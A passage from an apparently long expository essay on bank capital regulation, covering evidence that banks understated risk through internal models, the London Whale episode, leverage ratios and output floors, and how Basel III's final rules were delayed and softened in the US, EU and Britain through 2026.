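*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) looks at whole banks instead of single loans. It follows 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010 and compares each bank's ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets before and after its supervisor approved its models. The ratio fell by 2.9 percentage points on approval, adjusted for bank size, loan volume and the state of the economy. At the hypothetical bank with $1,000 million in assets and $40 million in capital, that would cut risk-weighted assets from $500 million to $471 million and raise the reported capital ratio from 8% to about 8.5%, with no new capital.

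Regulators intended some decline in risk weights, since Basel II was meant to stop requiring banks to hold too much capital against safe loans. It is more troubling that risk weights fell most at banks with little capital, in countries where the law gave supervisors weak powers, and where each supervisor had many banks with models to oversee. Among banks that failed or needed rescue during the crisis, average risk weights rose beforehand only at those that had not yet adopted models. At weak banks that had adopted them, reported risk was if anything lower just before the collapse.

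Mariathasan and Merrouche also asked whether the weak banks were just worse at modelling. They found no sign of this in the quality of the banks' loans, and the weak banks raised their dividends more than others after approval, which a bank worried about its capital should not do. But figures for a whole bank cannot show whether anyone altered a particular estimate. A weak bank also has a legitimate reason to move into safer assets once its models let it hold less capital against them. Mariathasan and Merrouche account for shifts between broad kinds of loan, but they could not see shifts within each kind.

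The same difficulty applies to a European Banking Authority comparison of 89 banks, in which almost 30% of the variation in risk weights remained after accounting for real differences between the banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche point out in a summary of their work that this remainder could be modelling mistakes or deliberate choices.

If close supervision makes a difference, governments need people who can challenge a bank's modellers. McNamara and colleagues report that after the crisis, one American bank regulator increased its staff of quantitative economists from 31 to 53 and began building its own models to check the banks'. A Treasury official told Reuters that this was a waste of time, in part because the government's experts had less experience than the banks'.

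### Checking forecasts against losses

A bad estimate of a loan's risk can take years to discover, but a trading desk knows its profit or loss every evening. The 1996 rules used these daily results to check banks' estimates of their trading risk. A bank reports its value at risk, the loss that its trading should exceed on only one day in a hundred. If it reports $30 million, it should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Supervisors count the days on which it does.

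Up to four such misses in a year put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone. The required capital is roughly the ten-day value at risk times a multiplier, which is 3 in the green zone, rises with the number of misses in the yellow zone, and is 4 in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone also has to convince its supervisor that the model is sound, and in the red zone the supervisor can withdraw permission to use it.

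Suppose a bank's true value at risk over ten days is $100 million.

| | Bank reports $100m | Bank reports $80m |
|---|---|---|
| Capital with a multiplier of 3 ($m) | 300 | 240 |
| Capital with a multiplier of 4 ($m) | 400 | 320 |

An honest bank with an accurate model will usually stay in the green zone and need $300 million in capital. A bank that reports $80 million needs only $240 million until the misses accumulate, and then at most $320 million. It needs $60 million less than the honest bank at first and may later need up to $20 million more. If it understates its risk by more than a quarter, it needs less capital than the honest bank even at the highest multiplier, so only extra scrutiny and the threat of losing permission to use its model can deter it.

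A bank that understates its risk may also go undetected. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve and the bank understates its value at risk by 12%, its losses will exceed the estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%. It still has a 44% chance of finishing the year in the green zone.

A bank should be most tempted to under-report its risk when it is short of capital. It may care little about a higher requirement next year, because by then it may have earned more or found it easier to sell shares. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested this on 16 large commercial banks, using 497 quarterly observations between 2002 and 2013. When a bank's equity relative to its assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more misses that quarter, compared with an average of 0.54.

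Bigger risks alone should not produce this result, because a bank that takes them should report a higher value at risk and still have a miss on one day in a hundred. The comparison also allows for lasting differences between banks, such as a poor risk department, and for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. From the result, Begley and colleagues estimate very roughly that a bank with that much less equity understates its value at risk by 20%.

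The models overestimated risk in calm years and greatly underestimated it in the crisis. A correct model should produce 0.63 misses a quarter, but the banks' models averaged 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 afterwards. The average over the whole period was 0.54, which makes the models look accurate. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the link between low equity and misses was more than four times as strong as at other times.

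A sudden change in markets can cause misses even when a bank models its risk honestly, and a bank that was badly prepared for the crisis might have lost equity and had more misses for the same reason. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank just inside the green zone has good reason to report cautiously and stay there, while a bank already heading for the yellow zone faces the extra scrutiny anyway, so it loses less by reporting aggressively. Banks heading for the yellow zone had 2.38 misses in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks just inside the green zone.

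This supports the paper's argument, but only 24 observations were in the yellow group, and a bank whose model failed last quarter may well have the same bad model this quarter. The comparison works only if models just above and below the line are equally good. The equity result is more convincing, since it isn't obvious why a model should get worse whenever the bank is short of capital.

The check can also fail when banks compare their forecasts with profit figures that include income the forecasts don't cover. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks included fees, commissions and revenue from trades made during the day. Suppose a bank's value at risk is $30 million and its positions lose $33 million on a day when it earns $5 million in fees. The combined loss is $28 million, so the bank records no miss. Frésard and Pérignon concluded that this practice could lead supervisors to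 accept bad models. A bank may have adopted it out of convenience, however.

In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) finds that a modest penalty is enough to make a bank report honestly if it strongly dislikes uncertainty, but a bolder bank needs a larger one. She concludes that the actual penalties would suit banks more cautious than the ones that exist. In data on 17 banks from 2002 to 2019, banks with more past misses were less likely to report switching to a model that raised their capital requirement, the opposite of what a penalty should achieve. A 2021 draft of the paper, with a slightly different sample, found that they were a little more likely to switch. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, but misses did not make banks much more likely to switch to stricter models in either version.

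A 2013 change to the American rules was supposed to capture trading risk better, but afterwards the American banks reported 35% less risk and had 50% more misses. Sizova also warns that Basel III halves the extra capital that banks must hold after too many misses. That warning seems overstated, because the same reform halved the basic multiplier from 3 to 1.5, so the largest surcharge still adds a third to the requirement.

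### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office managed a large portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out depending on whether borrowers default. That month it exceeded its value-at-risk limit four days in a row. The office could have reduced its positions, but according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, it responded by switching to a new model on 30 January, and its reported value at risk immediately fell by about half.

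The bank soon discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly and went back to the old one. Staff and managers had also disregarded several other risk measures and limits in the first quarter of the year. The portfolio, whose trader Bruno Iksil became known as the London Whale, eventually lost about $6.2 billion. According to a later news report, Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, the bank had used at least four models for these positions since January 2012.

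The timing strongly suggests that the breach and the change of model were connected. But the bank may have made an honest error in implementing the model, and the limit was an internal one on its own office, not a capital requirement. The episode is better evidence of how easily a new model can lower a bank's reported risk without reducing its actual risk. Outsiders who saw the lower figure could not have told from it alone that the positions were as dangerous as before.

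### Choosing a model in private

Banks could have done most of what these studies describe without falsifying a number. A bank's modellers have to choose how many years of past prices to use and how to simulate future ones, and several answers may be defensible. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that such choices systematically affect the trading risk banks report, and that banks with low equity tend to make less conservative choices. A supervisor who never sees the alternatives the bank rejected may find each choice reasonable.

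Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, calls this a hidden model problem and distinguishes it from the ordinary risk that a model is wrong. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs had several losses in a row that its models implied should each happen once in 10¹³⁵ years. A bank could make such an error because nobody understood the risk, or because it preferred the model that gave the lowest figure. These causes need different remedies, even though the resulting losses look the same.

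Colliard proposes a way to distinguish strategic model choice from honest mistakes. If banks choose models strategically, they should switch to more optimistic ones when loan demand rises or capital requirements tighten, because the capital they save is then worth more to them. Honest mistakes should not respond to either change. Several of these studies found that banks with less capital had lower risk estimates, which fits the strategic explanation, but none tested these two predictions directly.

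Supervisors could in principle solve the problem by penalising a bank when its losses are very unlikely under the model it reported. Counting misses on the trading book relies on this idea, which works if the models disagree about losses that the bank can survive. But suppose two models differ only about disasters. A bank with $100 million of loans reports the optimistic one and needs only $4 million of capital. For years its losses fit both models, so the supervisor can't tell which is right. Then the bank loses $6 million. The supervisor now knows that the model was probably too optimistic, but the bank has already failed and can't be penalised.

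Colliard considers several solutions to this problem. The state could promise to rescue only banks that had reported cautiously, though a government seems unlikely to keep that promise in a crisis. It could require every bank to hold enough capital to survive and pay its penalty, or it could reward banks for cautious reports. Colliard concludes that if none of these is possible and there are no penalties, capital requirements should depend less on what a bank reports about its own risk.

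A legibility rule for AI would have the same weakness if each developer chose its own test of whether humans can follow a plan. A developer could try several reasonable tests and adopt the one its plans passed most often, and outsiders would not know about the others. If the plans that slipped through caused rare but very large harms, a penalty afterwards would come too late, as it does for the failed bank.

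Many critics of internal models prefer a simple minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which no model can lower. Mariathasan and Merrouche favour it partly because of a model by Jürg Blum, in which such a minimum makes banks more honest. In Colliard's model, however, the minimum affects the safest banks most, because their risk-weighted requirements are the lowest, and it makes them lend less. Interest rates on loans then rise, so riskier banks have more to gain from understating their risk and lending more. Colliard's model allows for a whole range of bank types and loss sizes, whereas Blum's has only two of each. But Colliard assumes that each bank knows its true risk and cannot easily raise new capital, and he does not estimate how large the effect would be.

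## Crude minimums added after 2008

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee kept internal models but added two limits on how much they could reduce a bank's required capital. It announced a minimum leverage ratio in 2010 and an output floor in 2017. According to *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, Paul Volcker of the Federal Reserve had proposed a minimum leverage ratio of 5% to the central bank governors in Basel in 1984, but they rejected it.

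A bank's leverage ratio is its core capital divided by its total exposure, and under Basel III it must be at least 3%. Total exposure ignores risk weights, so a bank cannot raise its ratio by reporting a lower chance of default. It also includes commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet. A bank that moved loans to a conduit and promised to lend to the conduit would therefore reduce its capital requirement by less than under the older American ratio, which counted only balance-sheet assets.

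The output floor limits how far banks can lower their risk-weighted assets by using their own models. A bank calculates the total twice, once with its models and once with the standard method, and the modelled total may not be less than 72.5% of the standard one (Basel Committee, *Finalising Basel III*, 2017). The Committee acknowledged that banks had an incentive to minimise modelled risk weights, which fits the evidence from German and American loans. The same package set minimum values for banks' default estimates and stopped banks from modelling some assets, such as holdings of shares.

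### Which limit binds

The hypothetical bank has $1,000 million of assets and no off-balance-sheet business. Basel III requires core capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, up from 4%, before any buffers. The table shows the bank's requirement with its original assets and what it would be if the bank lent mostly to companies. The modelled figures are invented.

| $m | Original assets | Mostly company loans |
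|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets, standard method | 500 | 800 |
| Risk-weighted assets, bank's models | 300 | 450 |
| Core capital needed under the models alone | 18 | 27 |
| Core capital needed under the leverage ratio | 30 | 30 |
| Core capital needed under the output floor | 21.75 | 34.8 |

The bank has to meet the highest of the last three figures. With its original assets, that is the $30 million required by the leverage ratio. The standard method would require the same amount, so the bank's models save it no capital. With mostly company loans, the output floor is the highest figure. The models still save some capital in that case, because the standard method would require $48 million.

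Leaving buffers aside, the leverage ratio requires more capital than the modelled risk weights do when modelled risk-weighted assets are less than half of total exposure, because it is set at 3% of exposure and the risk-based minimum is 6% of risk-weighted assets. The floor requires more than the leverage ratio when risk-weighted assets under the standard approach are above about 69% of total exposure. The leverage ratio therefore mostly affects banks whose assets look safe, while the floor affects banks with riskier assets and models that produce low risk estimates.

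The world's largest banks have a surcharge on their risk-weighted capital requirement, and half of that surcharge is also added to their minimum leverage ratio. A bank with a 2% surcharge therefore needs a leverage ratio of 4% instead of 3%. Otherwise the surcharge would raise only the risk-weighted requirement, and the leverage ratio would bind less often at the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

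When the Committee consulted on a floor in 2016, GlobalCapital's *Basel isn't trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* objected that the leverage ratio already constrained models, and that a high floor would leave banks with little reason to maintain them. The first objection fails for the bank with mostly company loans, because if the leverage ratio were the only limit, models could cut that bank's requirement from $48 million to $30 million. The second objection is fairer, because at 90%, the highest floor then under discussion, models could have saved a bank at most a tenth of its requirement.

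The Basel Committee estimated that the output floor would be the tightest requirement for 41% of the European banks it sampled, but for only 6% of those in the Americas (*Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks*). One likely reason is that American law already stopped large banks from using models to go below the standard requirement. By October 2025, the floor was in effect in around 80% of member jurisdictions (Basel Committee, 2025), though often later than planned.

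### The case for simple rules

Supporters of a plain leverage limit think it is easier to monitor and harder to game, while supporters of detailed rules think a complicated world needs them. Kwak (2012) called the argument mostly a shouting match over broad principles when introducing an exception, a paper in which two Bank of England officials tried to settle the question with data.

Haldane and Madouros (2012) argued in *The dog and the frisbee* that bank regulators should prefer simple rules because nobody knows the true probabilities of financial losses. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant rather than by calculating the flight path. A large bank's models could require estimating several million parameters, yet a typical credit model used only 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle. A model with many parameters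 and little data tends to fit chance patterns in past data that won't last. In a simulation of share prices, even the model that had generated the prices needed more than 400 years of daily data to forecast better than a much simpler one.

Their main evidence came from about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, those 37 had risk-weighted capital ratios that did not differ significantly from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average. The best simple measure, the stock-market value of a bank's equity relative to its unweighted assets, explained about ten times as much as the risk-weighted ratio.

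Haldane and Madouros also thought 3% was too low. The largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis. A threshold of about 4% best balanced the risk of missing banks that failed against the risk of wrongly flagging banks that survived. The hypothetical bank would need $70 million of capital at 7% and $40 million at 4%, compared with $30 million under Basel III. Behn and colleagues later similarly concluded from their German results that simpler and more transparent rules would make banks safer.

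The crisis evidence is good reason to distrust the risk-weighted ratio, but weaker evidence of what a leverage ratio does once it becomes a rule. No international rule set a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis, so many of these banks had little reason to manage their leverage ratios. Banks' default estimates had also been more accurate before capital requirements depended on them.

A second test by Haldane and Madouros makes this worry more serious. They looked at about 8,500 American banks, mostly small, of which 442 had failed since 2007. Unlike in the first test, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. They suggested that because American banks were already subject to a leverage ratio, it may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets. Alternatively, they suggested, risk weights may work better for small banks, whose risks are easier to measure.

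To choose between these explanations, Haldane and Madouros tested whether complicated models predicted failures among these small banks better than simple ones. A model with five indicators of a bank's health, fitted to 100 banks, predicted other banks' failures less well than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. Even when fitted to 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity. This makes the second explanation seem somewhat less likely and the first more likely, which weakens the case for relying on a leverage ratio alone. They wanted regulators to drop internal models, keep simple risk weights, and put the leverage ratio on a more equal footing with the risk-weighted one, rather than rely on it alone.

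### Whether a simple ratio encourages risk

A leverage ratio could make a bank riskier. With its original assets, the hypothetical bank needs $30 million of capital under the leverage ratio but only $18 million under its models. It could sell $200 million of government bonds and lend the money to companies at a risk weight of 100%. Its modelled risk-weighted assets would rise from $300 million to $500 million, but it would still need only $30 million of capital. If the loans earned one percentage point more than the bonds, the bank would gain $2 million a year before losses.

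Once the risk-weighted requirement binds, a bank needs more capital to take any further risk. Under a leverage ratio alone, it could replace every safe asset it owned with a riskier one without adding capital. This is a good argument for using both ratios, but a weaker one for a low leverage ratio, because only a ratio high enough to bind makes the bank hold extra capital.

There is little evidence on how banks respond, and it is mixed. Furlong found little sign that the American minimum ratios of 1981 themselves made banks take more risk. In a comment letter to American regulators, Steele cited research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that attributed bond dealers' behaviour in the 2013 selloff more to differences in appetite for risk than to regulation. The United States adopted its stricter leverage ratio for the largest banks only in 2014, so this research is at best indirect evidence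 about that rule.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) said in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* that the largest American banks had consistently been lowering their risk-weighted assets relative to total assets. If the leverage ratio had been pushing them into riskier assets, that figure should have risen, unless they chose risks that the weights miss. Barr considered the fall a sign that banks were gaming the weights. It could also mean that they had bought safer assets, which would count even more against the claim that the leverage ratio drives banks towards risk.

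### Peer reviews without penalties

The new minimums achieve little if countries write weaker versions into their own law. In 2011 the Committee set up a programme in which members review one another's rules. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) describes the review of the United States. The head of the Swiss regulator led a team with experts from China, Japan and several European countries. The team compared American regulations with the Basel text and estimated how much each departure affected the capital ratios reported by a sample of large banks. They gave no credit where American rules were stricter.

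One team graded 13 parts of the American rules, and another graded 14 parts of the European Union's. The Basel Committee published both results on the same day, in *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* (2014) and *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014).

| Grade | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 7 parts | 8 parts |
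| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 2 | 1 |
| Non-compliant | 0 | 1 |
| Overall | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant |

The two low American grades were for securitisation and the standard method of measuring trading risk. Congress had banned the use of credit ratings in bank rules, and the regulators' substitute gave some banks a materially lower capital requirement for securitised assets. The European Union had exempted certain derivatives from a capital charge. Its rules on internal models were also too lenient, mainly for loans to small firms, larger companies and governments. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* noted that every other jurisdiction reviewed by then had been rated compliant.

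A bad grade carries no penalty because the Committee has no legal power over its members. Another government could restrict European banks in response, but nothing obliges it to, and shutting out so many large lenders would hurt its own borrowers. A bad grade therefore puts pressure on a government only through embarrassment and loss of influence. CEPS (2026), a Brussels research institute, argued against weakening the output floor in Europe because the European Union would lose its standing to demand that others apply the standards faithfully.

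Embarrassment seems to have some effect. In November 2014, before the American review was finished, US agencies proposed amendments to their rules on internal models. The Committee extended its deadline so that the changes could count, and the reviewers wrote that the grade for those rules would otherwise have been lower. The Committee has also softened the language of its grades, renaming "materially non-compliant" as "partially non-compliant" in October 2025 for what it called greater clarity.

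The reviews also do not examine how well supervisors do their work, whether banks classify bad loans properly, or whether any bank has enough capital. They would not have covered Japan's reluctance to make its banks admit losses in the 1990s. Reviewers of a legibility rule for AI would leave a similar gap if they read each country's law but did not check whether people could follow the plans that developers approved. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that the Committee has begun to review how members applied the 2017 changes to risk-weighted assets and the leverage ratio.

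### The American retreat to the Basel minimum

In 2014 the United States set stricter leverage requirements than Basel's for its largest banking groups. The groups needed 5% to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses, and their bank subsidiaries needed 6% to count as well capitalised. Regulators lowered both requirements in November 2025. A group now needs 3% plus half of its surcharge, as in Basel III. A subsidiary needs the same, up to a maximum of 4%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). The rule took effect on 1 April 2026, though banks could adopt it from 1 January.

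The regulators argued that the leverage ratio had stopped being a backstop. Bowman (2025), the Federal Reserve governor who led the change, said it had often become the requirement that determined a bank's capital, which discouraged low-risk, low-return business such as trading US government bonds. If the old ratio was binding, a banking group that added $100 billion of these bonds needed $5 billion more capital, whereas the risk-weighted rules can require no extra capital for bonds that a bank holds as an investment. The Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) added that a binding leverage ratio can encourage banks to swap safe assets for risky ones, but accepted that risk-weighted rules alone may not leave banks with enough capital.

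In a Federal Reserve staff memo, *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, Aiken, Hewko and colleagues (2025) estimated that the change would lower required core capital by $13 billion at the groups but by $219 billion at their bank subsidiaries. A hypothetical group with a 2% surcharge shows how the two figures can differ so much.

| $bn | Whole group | Its bank subsidiary |
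|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | 1,000 | 800 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 440 | 400 |
| Risk-weighted requirement, with buffers | 48.4 (11%) | 34 (8.5%) |
| Old leverage requirement | 50 (5%) | 48 (6%) |
| New leverage requirement | 40 (4%) | 32 (4%) |
| Capital needed before the change | 50 | 48 |
| Capital needed after the change | 48.4 | 34 |

The group's leverage requirement falls by $10 billion, but the group can release only $1.6 billion before its risk-weighted requirement binds. The subsidiary can release $14 billion, but most of that must stay elsewhere in the group. Aiken and colleagues argued from this that little of the money would reach shareholders, though they acknowledged that banks could now borrow more against risks that the weights miss.

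Barr dissented, pointing out that the groups' requirement would fall much further if regulators later loosened the risk-weighted rules or banks gamed them to shrink their risk-weighted assets, which a leverage ratio is meant to prevent. He also doubted that banks would use the room to trade government bonds in a crisis, when they would be pulling back in response to their own risk models. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Cook (2025) was sympathetic to the change for groups but opposed the 28% cut for subsidiaries, because capital in a foreign affiliate might not reach an American bank in time.

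The dissenters lost, but so did those who wanted to ease the ratio further. Miran, in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), wanted to exclude US government bonds and central bank reserves from the ratio. Barr had warned in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Proposal* (2025) that other countries would then exempt their own debt. The final rule kept these assets in the ratio. The regulators cited consistency with Basel to support the new level, so the international minimum may have helped determine where the easing stopped, but it did not protect the stricter American standard.

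In October 2026 Bowman said that banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). She had predicted this, and it is some evidence that the old ratio had held banks back. But banks buy government bonds for many reasons, including changes in interest rates, and Barr's main doubt was about what they would do under stress.

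Small American banks have been moving the other way. Many can choose to meet a single leverage ratio and ignore risk weights, though Barr (2025), in *Statement on Community Bank Leverage Ratio Proposal*, noted that many eligible banks had not done so. Walker (2026), in *CBLR overhaul opens door to 348 more banks*, reported that a rule change made this option available to 348 more banks and left only 60 community banks excluded. The simpler calculation helps small banks with few staff. But Haldane and Madouros had found that the leverage ratio predicted failure at the largest banks and not at small ones. The United States has now weakened the ratio for the largest banks while allowing more small banks to use it alone.

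## How the last Basel III rules were delayed and softened, 2017 to 2026

In December 2017, the Basel Committee completed a package of reforms that included the output floor. The package also changed how banks calculate capital for loans and for operational risk (losses from fraud, lawsuits or failed systems), and new trading rules accompanied it. As of early December 2026, the United States had still not adopted the package. The European Union was applying everything except the trading rules, and Britain was due to start in January 2027. American bankers call these reforms the Basel III endgame, and British regulators call them Basel 3.1.

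### From a 16% increase to a small cut

The American agencies first proposed their version in July 2023. They estimated that it would raise the common equity required of the affected banking groups by 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Common equity is the shareholders' own money, the strictest part of core capital. The banks objected strongly. The American Bankers Association's *ABA Banking Journal* (2024) described the requirements as far more stringent than the Basel Committee had recommended.

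In September 2024 Michael Barr, who then led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, outlined a weaker version that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirement by 9%. The agencies never issued it. The ABA Banking Journal reported that by December regulators expected to make "broad and material" changes to the 2023 proposal but had no plans to finish the rule before Donald Trump took office.

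The second full attempt, as Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls it, came on 19 March 2026. It combined the Basel rules with a change to the surcharge on the world's largest banks and new rules for smaller American banks. The Federal Reserve had also proposed changes to its annual stress test, which estimates what a large bank would lose in a severe recession and sets an extra capital buffer to match. Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026) estimated each part's effect on the largest and most international banks in *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*.

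| Change | Effect on required common equity |
|---|---|
| Basel proposal | +1.4% |
| Surcharge proposal | −3.8% |
| Stress tests: trading and operational losses | −4.3% |
| Stress tests: other changes | +1.9% |
| Total | −4.8% |

A bank that needed $100 billion of common equity would need $101.4 billion after the Basel change alone and $95.2 billion after all the changes together. The 1.4% rise is the figure to compare with the earlier 16% and 9%, although the three estimates cover somewhat different groups of banks. The 4.8% fall is how much the banks' requirements would change overall.

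The Basel proposal would raise capital requirements for trading and operational risk. The stress test already covered both risks, so staff cut the stress-test losses to avoid counting them twice. They expected the total capital for those risks to stay about the same. The table's lines for the Basel proposal and the stress test add up to a fall of 2.9%. If the staff are right about the offset, most of that fall comes from lower requirements for ordinary lending.

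### Over 20 deviations, or stricter than Basel

The March proposal is stricter than the 2017 agreement on loans and looser on trading. It would stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for loans, which Basel III still allows. Michelle Bowman, who had taken over from Barr as head of supervision, called this the most significant deviation. For trading, the proposal keeps internal models and drops the output floor. It would also cap the requirement at the standard method's figure, so a bank's model could lower its requirement but never raise it above that figure.

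Suppose a bank's only business is trading and the standard method requires $100 million of capital. If the bank's own model gives $60 million, Basel III's floor of 72.5% of the standard amount would raise the requirement to $72.5 million, while the American proposal would leave it at $60 million. If the model gives $130 million, Basel III would require $130 million and the American proposal $100 million. Under the American proposal, the bank would therefore need only the lower of the model's figure and the standard one.

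Barr, by now an ordinary governor, cast the only vote against the proposals. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), he counted more than 20 material downward deviations from Basel III and feared that they "could trigger a race to the bottom on standards". One would give all securitised assets a lower capital charge that Basel III reserves for simple and transparent ones. He thought each might be defensible alone but that together they made the framework much weaker. A staff member, Cecily Boggs, had told the same meeting that the proposal was still stricter in aggregate than the Basel standards.

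Both could be right, because Barr was counting the places where the proposal falls short, while the staff were adding up capital. One requirement far above the standard could outweigh 20 smaller deviations below it. The Basel Committee's reviewers would probably side with Barr, since in 2014 they gave the United States no credit for rules stricter than the standard.

There was a similar disagreement about trading. Barr said that the changes to market risk, including the stress test, would reduce capital by 5.8%. Staff accepted a reduction of about 6% for market risk narrowly defined, but found a moderate increase when they also counted the risk that derivatives customers fail to pay and the operational risk that comes with trading income. The wider definition seems a fairer measure of the capital a trading business needs. But the overall increase is less reassuring if the narrow category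 is where banks can most easily make their models understate risk, as the studies of banks' trading estimates suggest.

The agencies closed the comment period on 18 June. On 30 September the Federal Reserve approved its final stress-test changes, again by six votes to one, and will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Basel and surcharge rules to be final shortly. *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter citing the Federal Reserve's official notice, gave 10 December as the date of the final vote.

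### Europe postpones twice, then offsets

The European Union's law on the 2017 package entered into force in July 2024 and has applied since January 2025, except for its trading rules. The Basel Committee had first agreed the trading rules in January 2016, after the crisis showed that banks had far too little capital against trading losses. It revised them in 2019. Its members were supposed to apply them from January 2022, but the pandemic delayed this to 2023.

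European legislators had planned for possible delays elsewhere by letting the European Commission, the Union's executive, postpone the trading rules by up to two years and adjust them for up to three if other countries deviated significantly. The Commission used the first power almost at once. In July 2024 it moved the start to January 2026 because the United States had neither applied the rules nor made clear when or how it would.

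In June 2025 the European Commission postponed the start again, to January 2027. Announcing the delay in *Commission proposes to postpone by one additional year* (2025), Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, said she was worried by "hesitations elsewhere" but promised that the Union would not join a "race-to-the-bottom". A month earlier, central bank governors and heads of supervision from the Basel Committee's member countries had unanimously reaffirmed that they expected to implement Basel III "in full, consistently and as soon as possible".

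That used up the Commission's power to postpone the trading rules, so it adjusted them instead. On 4 June 2026 it adopted an act under which the rules, officially called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), start in January 2027 with most of their cost removed until 31 December 2029. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* gives as a reason that other major jurisdictions were "expected to delay FRTB implementation for at least a year". The act was to take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected within three months, or six if they extended the period.

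The main device is an optional multiplier for banks whose trading capital requirement would rise under the new rules. If a bank's requirement is €1,000 million under the old rules and €1,250 million under the new ones, a multiplier of 0.8 brings it back to €1,000 million. Each bank has its own multiplier, which is reset every three months to reflect the methods the bank is then using. A second bank whose requirement falls from €1,000 million to €900 million doesn't use the multiplier and keeps the reduction. Assuming the multiplier fully offsets any increase, the two banks together need €1,900 million, down from €2,000 million under the old rules, even though the reform was meant to raise trading capital.

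The act also loosens the checks on banks' models. A trading desk was supposed to lose the use of its model if the model failed to track the desk's actual profits and losses, but until 2030 this test will be used only for monitoring. The European Commission argues in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) that desks had failed the test for reasons that may have had nothing to do with bad models, and that other countries had also made it non-binding. Another clause sets governments' default probability to zero when banks model the default risk of their trading positions, so the favourable treatment of government debt in Basel I has reappeared in the internal models.

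The Commission adopted these adjustments before the American rule was final, aiming them at points where deviations elsewhere had appeared or were "extremely likely". *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes 2026) reported that the Commission would start work later in the year on permanent changes to keep European banks level with American ones. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes 2026) reported that the American rejection of the output floor had left Europe with difficult decisions. This is early support for Barr's fear that other countries would copy the American deviations.

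### Britain waits for the United States

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published near-final rules in September 2024 and delayed their start by six months, to January 2026. In January 2025, after consulting the Treasury, it delayed them another year, to January 2027. It said the second delay "allows more time for greater clarity to emerge" about American plans, and also cited competitiveness and economic growth.

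British banks will start 18 months later than first planned, but the regulator kept the date for full implementation at January 2030 by shortening the transition. The final rules of January 2026 made no substantive changes to the near-final ones outside trading, according to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow. They delayed the new rules for trading models by another year, to January 2028. Until then, banks can keep using the models they already have permission for.

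| | Lending and other rules | Trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Final vote reported for 10 December 2026 | Same vote |
| European Union | In force since January 2025 | January 2027, with increases offset until the end of 2029 |
| Britain | January 2027, in full by 2030 | January 2027 for the standard method, January 2028 for models |

While the Europeans and the British used American delay as a reason to wait, American officials mostly cited other countries' adjustments to justify their own. When Bowman asked whether the United States could implement Basel III and improve on it at the same time, Boggs replied that "not just us, but other jurisdictions" were still completing their implementation, and that countries typically make targeted adjustments. Bowman said that if the Basel Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should belong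 to it.

### Why nobody wants to go first

In the 1980s, competitive equality was the main argument for a common rule. Once governments have agreed on the rule but not yet applied it, the same aim becomes an argument for delay, because a country that applies the rule on time puts its own banks at a disadvantage until the others catch up.

The two-country table can show how much this matters. A strict rule is worth *s* = 3 a year to the country that applies it, and business worth *b* = 5 a year moves from a strict country to a lax one. Suppose North applies the rule now, South follows after *T* years, and both look *H* years ahead. North's total is

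(*s* − *b*)*T* + *s*(*H* − *T*) = *sH* − *bT*.

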